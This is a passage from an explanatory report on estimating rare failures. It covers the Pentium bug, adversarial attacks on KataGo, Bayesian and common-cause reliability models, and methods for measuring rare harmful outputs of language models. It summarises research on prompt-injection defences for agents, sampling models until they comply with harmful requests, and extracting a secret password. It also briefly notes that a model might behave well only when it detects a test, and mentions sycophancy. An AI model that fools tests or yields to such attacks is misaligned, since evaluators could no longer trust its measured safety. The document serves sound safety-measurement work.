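*Intel's $475 million error* mostly sides with Intel, because Nicely seems to have been the only person to notice the fault in ordinary use. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error usually affected only the ninth or tenth digit, where few people would have spotted it. IBM had reason to exaggerate the problem because it made a competing processor. Edelman (1997) doubted that anyone could work out the risk to Pentium users. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a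 cost of $475 million.

### Attackers who look for failures

Anyone with a faulty Pentium could divide 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and get a wrong answer every time. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that one of the chip's engineers thought this explained the public outcry. Once somebody knows an input that causes a failure, its rarity in ordinary use no longer protects the system, and an attacker who can choose the inputs needs to find only one that causes a failure.

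A well-known example is KataGo, which in 2022 was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacking program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo would respond to any position.

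The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to amateurs. It had learned to set up positions in which KataGo formed a large ring of stones and failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of the time. Human experts could learn this strategy and use it without a computer, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

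KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the improved program no longer lost to the original attacker. After they trained the attacker further, it won 92% of games. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained the attacker and defender against each other in turn. The final defender could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it at one strong setting. A program trained by KataGo's method, but with a different kind of neural network, had the same weakness.

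Go should be an easy case, because the rules are fixed and the attacker can only place stones or pass. Later work on other systems has produced similar results. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 16%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak point. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences for AI agents, which can follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Its attack program rewrites the instructions until they get past the defence being tested. The defences that worked best restricted the sources from which an agent could take the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

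Developers can use the same kind of search to find faults before release, which is far more efficient than waiting for random tests to fail. But if a search finds no faults, a different searcher or more effort might still find one. The defended KataGo looked safe until Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker. Developers also need random tests because a successful search doesn't estimate how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

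### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system's reliability before they test it. They may have succeeded with the same methods in the past, or know that the design is simple. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but when the reliability target is very strict, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior belief.

Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but testers can run it for only a thousand. An engineer who is satisfied after a clean test could have put the chance at 45.8% beforehand, in which case the test raised it only to 50%. A clean test would give someone who initially doubted the system little reason to change their mind.

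A good record on earlier projects justifies only modest confidence in the next one. If a development method has met its target on all *n* previous projects, and an observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the observer should put the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product will miss a target of one failure in a billion hours. The formula also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

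Conservative Bayesian methods rely less on the engineer's opinion. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program has no faults, but has no idea how often it would fail if it had any. The method assigns the remaining 10% to the failure rate that makes the prediction worst. After *n* tests without a failure, that rate is about 1/*n*, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests and a much lower one would add little risk. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most about 0.04/*n*.

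If an engineer is 90% confident before testing that a program is perfect, then after 100,000 clean tests the chance that its next use fails is at most about one in 2.5 million. The 3/n rule gives a 95% limit of only one in 33,000 from the same tests, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The lower figure depends on the engineer's initial confidence, which the tests can scarcely check. If the program had a fault that caused one failure in a billion uses, 100,000 clean tests would raise the engineer's confidence that it was perfect from 90% to 90.001%.

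### What operating history adds

Systems in service accumulate far more operating hours than any laboratory test can. A 2015 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, estimates that critical computers on airliners such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate took hundreds of millions of hours of operation, so the evidence came long after regulators had to decide whether the aircraft could carry passengers.

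A system with a good record can also fail suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell company's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that such predictions often rest on the false assumption that each use of a program is like the toss of a coin whose odds never change. A program that cannot handle 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program might keep a count that returns to zero after 65,535, so that it works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next use.

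Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples do not meet the conditions the calculation requires. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call it a textbook mistake to test a date-dependent program without sampling all the dates on which people will use it. They think constant odds are reasonable for reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart and one is unlikely to affect the next. More general models exist for cases where the odds change.

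These replies show that the mathematics holds, but testers can sample dates properly only if they realise that dates matter. A million copies running for one day in 2019 would accumulate 24 million error-free hours, none of them on a leap day. A large number of users provides good evidence about faults with local triggers, such as the arrival of twins, but almost none about faults with triggers that no user has yet encountered. The five months without failures before the CrowdStrike outage were weak evidence for the same reason, because no customer's sensor had yet needed to read the 21st field.

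A system's operating history is also a poor guide to its reliability in new uses. Daniels and Tudor give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed catastrophically under operating conditions that differed from Ariane 4's.

Daniels and Tudor trust the historical record more, and use it to defend DO-178. They say that in nearly 30 years, investigators have not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on software that followed the standard but failed to meet its own requirements. They take this as evidence that following the standard is enough. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is a loose statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems had met the one-in-a-billion target, and that the standard was the reason. That criticism seems fair, though the safety record is impressive.

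### What a proof covers

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including inputs that testers would never think to try. It holds no matter how often each input occurs or who chooses it. Division has an exact definition, so a computer-checked proof could have exposed the missing entries in the Pentium's table. Pratt is less enthusiastic about proofs checked by hand, because such proofs are unreliable and may persuade engineers that a computer check is unnecessary.

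Daniels and Tudor report that faster computers have made automated proof much more practical since the 1990s. In a 2018 trial on automotive software with 48 planted errors, human reviewers and two automated tools all found every one. The tool based on formal proof also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and generally took 60% to 80% less time. (Tudor works for the company that makes it.)

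A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed reverse thrust until it detected the aircraft's weight on both main wheels. The software did what its requirements specified, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, so proving that it met them would not have prevented either kind of accident. Daniels and Tudor agree that requirements are the weak point of aviation software.

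Engineers cannot yet use this approach for most of what an AI model does. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks, and that critical systems also need near-complete understanding of how they work. They consider this infeasible for AI because training produces the internal workings and nobody can follow them in detail. A proof would also need exact definitions of qualities such as a frank answer or a faithful summary, and none exist. AI developers therefore depend more on testing than aircraft engineers do, and they must restart their count of error-free tests each time they retrain a model.

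## How rare failures of language models are estimated before release

AI developers who test a language model can work out how likely it was to give a particular harmful answer, even when the answer it gave was harmless. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities.

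Testers estimate a language model's failure rate as the probability that an input from a chosen source leads to a bad output, as judged by a yes-or-no test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this low probability estimation when the probability is too small for random sampling to find. A tester who sees no failures in 65,000 runs cannot tell a rate of one in a hundred million from one in a trillion. At a billion uses a day, the first rate means about ten failures a day and the second about one every three years.

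Testers can improve their estimates of rare failures in three main ways. They can sample risky cases more often and correct for the oversampling, extend a trend from the riskiest cases they have seen, or break a rare failure into steps that are each more likely.

### What testers can measure

Testers can easily put the same request to a model thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), using 313 harmful requests and five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always wrote the most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

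Using token probabilities takes even less computation. If a harmful sentence has 20 tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of one half after the tokens before it, the model will write that sentence about once in a million answers. A tester can calculate this in a single pass through the model, without generating any answers. But the figure covers only that exact sentence, and a model can usually express the same thing in many other ways.

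Anyone who has a copy of the model can also record and alter its *activations*, the numbers it calculates between receiving the input and producing a token.

### Importance sampling

Suppose one letter in 100,000 contains an unusual abbreviation for micrograms, and a hospital's model misreads it in 10% of those letters. The failure rate is one in a million letters. A tester who suspects the abbreviation can build a test set of 1,000 letters, half of which contain it, and will see about 50 failures. Letters with the abbreviation are 50,000 times as common in the test set as in real use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/50,000 of a failure. The total is then 0.001 failures in 1,000 letters, or one in a million.

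This is *importance sampling*. If an input *x* has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test set, each failure counts for

p(x) / q(x)

and the estimate is the total divided by the number of tests. It is correct on average as long as every input that could fail has some chance of appearing in the test set.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far too low in almost every test. Suppose the model also makes a different mistake in one ordinary letter in 100,000, which raises the true failure rate to 11 in a million. The test set has only 500 ordinary letters, so 99.5% of the time the tester will miss this mistake and still report about one in a million. The other 0.5% of the time, the estimate is about one in 500, because ordinary letters are half as common in the test set as in real use and the failure therefore counts double.

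The tester in this example already suspected the abbreviation, but Wu and Hilton had a computer search for risky inputs. They used three small language models and eight sources of random text, such as Python code and Spanish words. They counted it as a "failure" when the model ranked one chosen token above all others. To find each token's true probability of being ranked first, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source through each model. They then picked tokens whose probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

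One search method calculates how much each input token raises the chosen token's score and samples helpful tokens more often, treating each position in the text separately. A second method changes one token at a time and tends to keep changes that raise the score. It can find tokens that matter only in combination, such as two matching tokens at the end of a text. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and the first did better on the smaller models while the second did better on the larger ones.

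Testers can also use importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, sample its answers, and weight each failure by the original model's probability of writing that answer divided by the copy's. Angell and colleagues made the copy by calculating a fixed pattern from the average difference between safe and unsafe examples and adding it to the model's activations. With 500 to 1,000 samples per prompt, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

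The weights can easily become extreme. If the copy makes every token in a failing answer just 10% likelier than the original does, an answer of 100 tokens becomes about 14,000 times likelier. An answer that fails in a different way may become rarer, so that testers miss it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) therefore retrain the copy with a penalty for departing from the original, and strengthen the penalty when a few answers start to dominate the estimate.

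They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training of the copy. That is far more than the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report, but most of the gap is probably because these events are so rare, since ordinary sampling needs more runs for rarer events.

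The estimates were still rough. For a typical event rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates, each made from 128 samples, fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues also tried the method of Dorman and colleagues, which repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and keeps or rejects each change, but it found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

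### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling needs failures to reweight, and a search may not find any. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and favours methods that do not depend on finding an input that causes a failure. Wu and Hilton, who work at the centre, give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 binary digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but one can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the digits as random.

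They tried a similar idea on their small models. The method splits the activations from just before the model scores its possible outputs into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It then pairs every recorded value of one part with every recorded value of the other, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A forecaster might similarly pair every past temperature with every past humidity to estimate how often a day is both hot and humid. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than either search. A cruder method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same guess for every token.

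Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth developing, because a developer could train a model to lower the estimated failure rate directly. With importance sampling, that amounts to training the model on the failures that a search has found. KataGo's developer trained the program in much the same way, and new attackers still beat it.

### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability *p* that a given query produces the bad behaviour. They convert it into a score that rises with *p*,

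ψ = −log(−log p)

and look at the share of queries, S, that score above each value of ψ. The statistics of extreme values suggests that for many distributions log S is close to a straight line, aψ + b, among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the result as

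Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the bad behaviour, the tenth riskiest has a one in a million chance, and the fitted line passes through both. Then *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −19.5. For 100,000 queries, Q is about −1.41, which converts back to a probability of one in 60.

| Number of queries | Probability that one query in this many exceeds |
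|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

In this example, a tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. The riskiest of *n* queries exceeds the forecast Q(n) about 63% of the time, so the forecast is not an upper bound. Total risk can also be high when no single query is very risky. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

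Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

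Across all sample sizes, the straight-line method underestimated the risk of the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was about 50-fold for the straight-line method and 250-fold for the log-normal method. Most of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been wrong by far more.

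Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. They predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and were correct 75% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method tends to overestimate because a line through the top ten scores of a small sample runs too high on average, even when the true tail is straight. That bias is on the safe side, but a rare type of high-risk query can reverse it. In one of their experiments, a program had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. The test set had about an 86% chance of containing no such grid, in which case the line would be fitted only to the easy grids. The larger set, which represented real use, had about a 95% chance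 of containing at least one grid full of traps.

Schwarzer and Niekum saw the same problem with a language model told to keep a password secret. In one illustration, the forecast gave the most dangerous prompt a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true figure was 93%. They then trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast. The average squared error of the forecasts fell about 60-fold, so the typical error fell roughly eightfold. This training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. When they turned it off in the illustration, the forecast became accurate because the worst prompt now extracted the password about 98% of the time.

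### Working back from a less safe model

Developers often fine-tune a model to make a failure rarer, and then cannot tell how rare it has become. One way to estimate this is to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the token probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version. They measure the failure rate in blends that fail often, then extrapolate the trend to Qwen 3 4B itself.

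Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reduce the number of measurements to one in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. The model fails if it writes a plain comparison, because the time the comparison takes can reveal something about the secret. Both the original and the fine-tuned model usually produce no failures in 2,000 attempts.

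Their method reverses the effect of the fine-tuning and exaggerates it. It multiplies each token's probability in the original model by

(original probability / fine-tuned probability)^α

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and higher values give increasingly unsafe versions. If fine-tuning had cut an unsafe token from 1% to 0.5%, an α of 4.5 would raise it to about 19%.

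At that setting, 124 of 1,024 answers in the password example failed, or 12%. The researchers then calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as α falls, using the token probabilities of the 124 failing answers to work out how much rarer each one becomes when α drops slightly. If each whole step down in α cut the rate fivefold, the original model would fail in about nine of every 100,000 answers and the fine-tuned model in about two. To choose α, they first measure how far the altered model's answers have drifted from the original's, which doesn't require anyone to judge the answers.

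Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Each batch needed about 1,000 judged answers, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. On short pieces of code, importance sampling had a typical error of 19%, compared with 36% for this method, but needed about four times as many judged answers.

Longer code could fail in several ways, and the unsafe version seldom produced some of them. In one such case, importance sampling gave estimates 60 to 80 times too low, while the extended line was 31% too high. The line could also be far off, and one of its estimates was eight times too low. Without a direct count to compare with, a developer cannot tell which of these cases applies.

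### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Suppose a failure requires six steps in a row, and one attempt in ten gets through each step. The failure rate is then one in a million. A tester can start 1,000 attempts, keep the 100 or so that get through the first step, copy them until there are 1,000 again, and do the same for each remaining step. After about 6,000 partial attempts, the tester has measured the chance of getting through each step and can multiply the six chances to estimate the failure rate.

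Answers from a language model rarely have such clear steps. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics that needs only a rough sign of progress. The method starts many answers, pauses them after a few tokens, and groups them by how likely they seem to end badly. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

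For instance, if 98 of 100 unfinished answers look ordinary and two look risky, the method might generate 50 continuations of each kind. The ordinary continuations share a total weight of 0.98 and the risky ones share 0.02, so each risky continuation has a weight of 0.0004. If five risky continuations and no ordinary ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.002, or one in 500. Any sorting rule gives the right failure rate on average, but a poor rule does little to make the estimate more precise.

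Liu and colleagues tested several sorting rules for estimating how often a small model that writes children's stories would continue one opening in a toxic way. Sorting by a toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, presumably because the first few words seldom show where a story is going. The best rule, which sorted by the model's activations at first and by the toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

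The average estimate under that rule was within 5% of the reference value, but the experiment was less precise than this suggests. The reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 came from only about 13 failures in about a million ordinary samples, so it could easily be wrong by a quarter. Individual estimates also varied by more than the rate itself. In tests on larger models, the requests reported in detail had failure rates from 0.25% to about 4%, rates that ordinary sampling can measure fairly well.

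Splitting also lets testers judge its answers again when the definition of harm changes, because all of them come from the original model. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, splitting estimates that used the best sorting rules stayed within about 2% of the reference at the widest setting. Estimates that reused samples from two methods aimed at the old definition were about 60% too low.

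### Scoring the estimates

To compare methods, researchers have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Ordinary squared error is useless here, because an estimate of one in a million is numerically very close to a true rate of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton use a penalty that depends only on the ratio between the true probability P and the estimate E:

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

| Estimate | Wu and Hilton's penalty | Squared error in powers of ten |
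|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 4 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 1 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 4 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite |

Estimating a failure rate as zero is the most dangerous mistake, because a developer may treat the estimate as permission to release the model. Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate". They mention a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never showed one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 attempts. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

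An infinite penalty is awkward for comparing methods, since one estimate of zero outweighs everything else. Wu and Hilton avoided it by adjusting each method's results to fit the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the penalty with the integral, from P to E, of

(t − P) / (t + ε)^α

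The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero large but finite. The parameter α controls how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. Both errors are penalized about equally when α is 1.5, and the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's penalty when α is 2 and ε is zero.

They rescored Wu and Hilton's methods alongside their own splitting method, which works on activations. The best method depended on α, which sets how much worse a low estimate is than a high one. When the two were equally bad, the splitting method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When low estimates were much worse, the method that pairs up activations did best, because its estimates are usually too high. The two search methods often returned zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had corrected those zeros, which probably explains why the search methods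 did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison.

A developer deciding whether to release a model would have good reason to prefer the method that tends to overestimate. Someone choosing which of a hundred possible failures to fix first might prefer the more balanced method, since exaggerated estimates could lead them to work on the wrong failures.

### Limits of the estimates

All of these methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already defined. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update, so it could not have used these methods to estimate how often the model would give sycophantic responses.

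Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is a failure. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. Even an accurate estimate of how often the judge flags answers will then overstate the failure rate about a thousandfold, and reweighting doesn't correct this. A judge that overlooks one type of failure makes the estimate too low. The most precise experiments avoided these errors by choosing events that a simple program can check, such as whether a token appears, but few of the failures that worry developers are so easy to define.

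Small differences between test inputs and real ones can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would comply about once in a million attempts with the original wording and 19% of the time with the most effective rewording. The first rate is too low for them to have checked directly, but a few dozen samples would be enough to confirm the second. They could predict the risk of unseen rewordings quite well from a sample of others. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both the sample and the unseen set. Predicting the risk of new requests would be a harder test.

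Jones and colleagues likewise assume that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers have an incentive to send different kinds of queries. A model might also behave well only when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophe on inputs from a source broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident.

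Most of the methods need a copy of the model or its full token probabilities, so outside testers can use them only on open models or with the developer's help. The language-model experiments also covered only single tokens, short answers or multiple-choice questions. None tested an AI agent on a long task, where it might take hundreds of actions and each could change its next input.

Even if a hospital knew that its model misread exactly one letter in a million, it would not know whether a second model, bought as a check, would misread the same letter.

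## How engineers calculate the chance that backups fail together

Nuclear engineers have faced the same question about backups for decades. Suppose a reactor has two *channels*, each with its own sensor, logic and switch, and either one can shut the reactor down. Each channel fails on one demand in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in a million, and with a third such channel, all three would fail on one in a billion.

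Real channels do much worse than this. For example, if one technician adjusts both sensors wrongly, neither channel will respond. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several components fail together from a shared cause. Engineers have known that this is a dominant reason redundant systems fail since the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s US assessment of nuclear accidents, according to *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013).

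### The beta factor

The simplest way to allow for common causes is the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures in which the whole group fails at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) credits it to Fleming and notes that it is still the default method in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

If each channel fails with probability *p*, a share β of those failures disables both channels, and the rest are independent. The probability that both fail is about

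βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With *p* at 0.001 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million. The pair therefore fails about 51 times in a million demands, instead of once if the channels failed independently. A third identical channel makes the second term negligible but doesn't change the first, so the total falls only from 51 to 50.

Under this model, identical backups can make a system at most 1/β times as reliable as a single channel, or 20 times when β is 5%. Halving *p* for two channels roughly halves the chance that both fail, whereas it would cut that chance to a quarter if the channels were independent. Lowering β from 5% to 1% helps about as much as making every channel five times as reliable.

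When failures are rare, β for a pair is almost equal to the correlation *r* from the first section.

### Failures of two, three or more components

The beta factor treats every common cause as disabling the whole group, but a real one may disable two pumps out of four. The *alpha-factor model* therefore counts failure events by size:

αₖ = (events in which exactly *k* components fail) / (all failure events)

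Suppose a plant with two pumps records 100 failure events, and both pumps fail in two of them. Then α₂, the share of events in which both pumps fail, is 2%. If the other 98 events are split evenly, each pump has failed 49 times alone and twice with the other. So β, the share of one pump's failures in which the other also fails, is 2/51, or 3.9%. An engineer who confuses α₂ with β will be wrong by a factor of about two.

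In a group of *m* components that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that a common cause disables all of them is

p × mαₘ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ)

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates alpha factors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from the records of American nuclear plants. In its generic estimates, 2.05% of failure events in a pair disable both components (α₂), 0.47% in a group of three disable all three, and 0.25% in a group of four disable all four. The table applies these values to channels that each fail once in a thousand demands.

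| Number of channels | All fail, per million demands, if independent | With β at 5% | With generic alpha factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 50 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 50 | 10 |

Adding a third channel here cuts joint failures by about two-thirds, which is more than the beta factor suggests. If the channels failed independently, it would cut them by a factor of a thousand.

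Engineers can also use alpha factors to assess voting systems. Some reactors have three channels and shut down only when two of them agree, so that one faulty channel can't cause a needless shutdown. With the generic values, two or more channels fail together, and the system with them, about 59 times in a million demands, which is slightly more often than a plain pair of channels fails.

### Groups with identical pairs

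How often any two components fail together isn't enough to predict how often larger groups will. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of common-cause failure after adjusting them to agree exactly on every pair. In the lethal-shock model, a rare shock disables everything. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks are more frequent, but each component has only a small chance of failing in each one.

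If β is 5% for every pair in both models, the lethal-shock model predicts that three of the channels above will all fail in about 50 of every million demands, while the binomial model predicts about 3 in a million. An engineer who had studied only pairs could not tell which model was right.

The gap grows with the size of the group. Lagos and Ávila calculated how many components in a 30-component system fail, on average, the first time anything does:

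| β for every pair | Lowest average among the six models | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 15.0 |

A low average can hide a risk of total failure. At 5%, the lethal-shock model gives the lowest average, but about one first failure in 570 disables all 30 components, while the others disable just one. Under the binomial model, the first failure often disables several components but practically never all 30. In the first section's example of a thousand hospitals, one correlation likewise fitted both frequent small clusters and a very rare total failure. Counting events by size, as the alpha-factor model does, would show which pattern applies if there were enough large events to count.

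### Causes and coupling

A common-cause failure needs a cause and a *coupling*, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. Suppose a technician services four pumps in one afternoon and packs them all with the wrong grease. The mistake is the cause, and the shared maintenance is the coupling. Even without preventing the mistake, a manager could break the coupling by having different people service the pumps in different weeks.

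Components can also share a design, a supplier, a location or a program. For these calculations, the NRC groups components that are considered likely to fail together, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. If two pumps stop because a shared power supply fails, Ma and Kvarfordt do not count that as a common-cause failure of the pumps, because the fault is in other equipment.

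In the records from 1997 to 2020, shared design was the most common factor linking failures, followed by maintenance and then environment. Among the events since 2006 in which every component failed completely, shared environment was the most common. Analysts most often identified a change in maintenance as the defence, ahead of using more varied equipment. These are simple counts of events, so they don't show which factor links failures most strongly, but they suggest that buying a different make of pump is only one of several remedies.

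The cause of one component's failure is a clue to whether others will fail too. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate alpha factors for five groups of causes. For pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 1.1% overall but 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. If debris caused one pump to fail, its partner is therefore about three times as likely to fail too as it would be if the cause were unknown. Ma and colleagues warn that these figures combine data from dissimilar equipment, and for general use they prefer estimates based on the type of component.

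### Where the values come from

The NRC's figures come from failure reports that plants submit to the regulator and to an industry database. The table shows some of Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates for groups of two, based mainly on data from 2006 to 2020, with the equivalent beta factors. (Travelling screens are moving meshes that keep debris out of the cooling water.)

| Component and failure | α₂ | Equivalent β |
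|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pumps fail to start | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Generic value, for components without their own data | 2.05% | 4.0% |
| Service water strainers become blocked | 7.0% | 13% |
| Travelling screens become blocked in extreme conditions | 15.3% | 27% |

The screens have a high value because a storm that fills the water with debris reaches all of them. An engineer who used the generic value for the screens would underestimate their joint failures by a factor of more than six.

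Even the pump figure is uncertain. It is based on about 340 single failures but only four common-cause events, and its 90% range is 0.17% to 2.6%. Some of the counting also requires judgement. If three components have deteriorated without failing outright, analysts might record 81% of a single failure, 18% of a double failure and 1% of a triple one.

Larger groups need even more judgement, because analysts may never have seen all the components fail together. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a system of four components with 36 failure events. A single component failed in 35 of them, and two failed together in the other. Simple counting would put α₄, the fraction of events in which all four fail, at zero. Bayesian analysts avoid this by adding imaginary events that represent their prior beliefs. If they add ten events and count 0.5% of them as fourfold failures, α₄ is 0.11%. If they add four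 events, one each for one, two, three and four components failing, α₄ is 2.5%, 23 times as high. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming" and recommend calculating a range for α₄ from many plausible priors.

The data are also becoming scarcer. American plants had about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001, but only about three a year between 2017 and 2020. This is good for safety, and the generic α₂ has halved since an earlier estimate, so joint failures have also become a smaller share of all failures. But Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become steadily harder and think it may need a new method. They planned an update for 2026 with data from 2011 to 2025.

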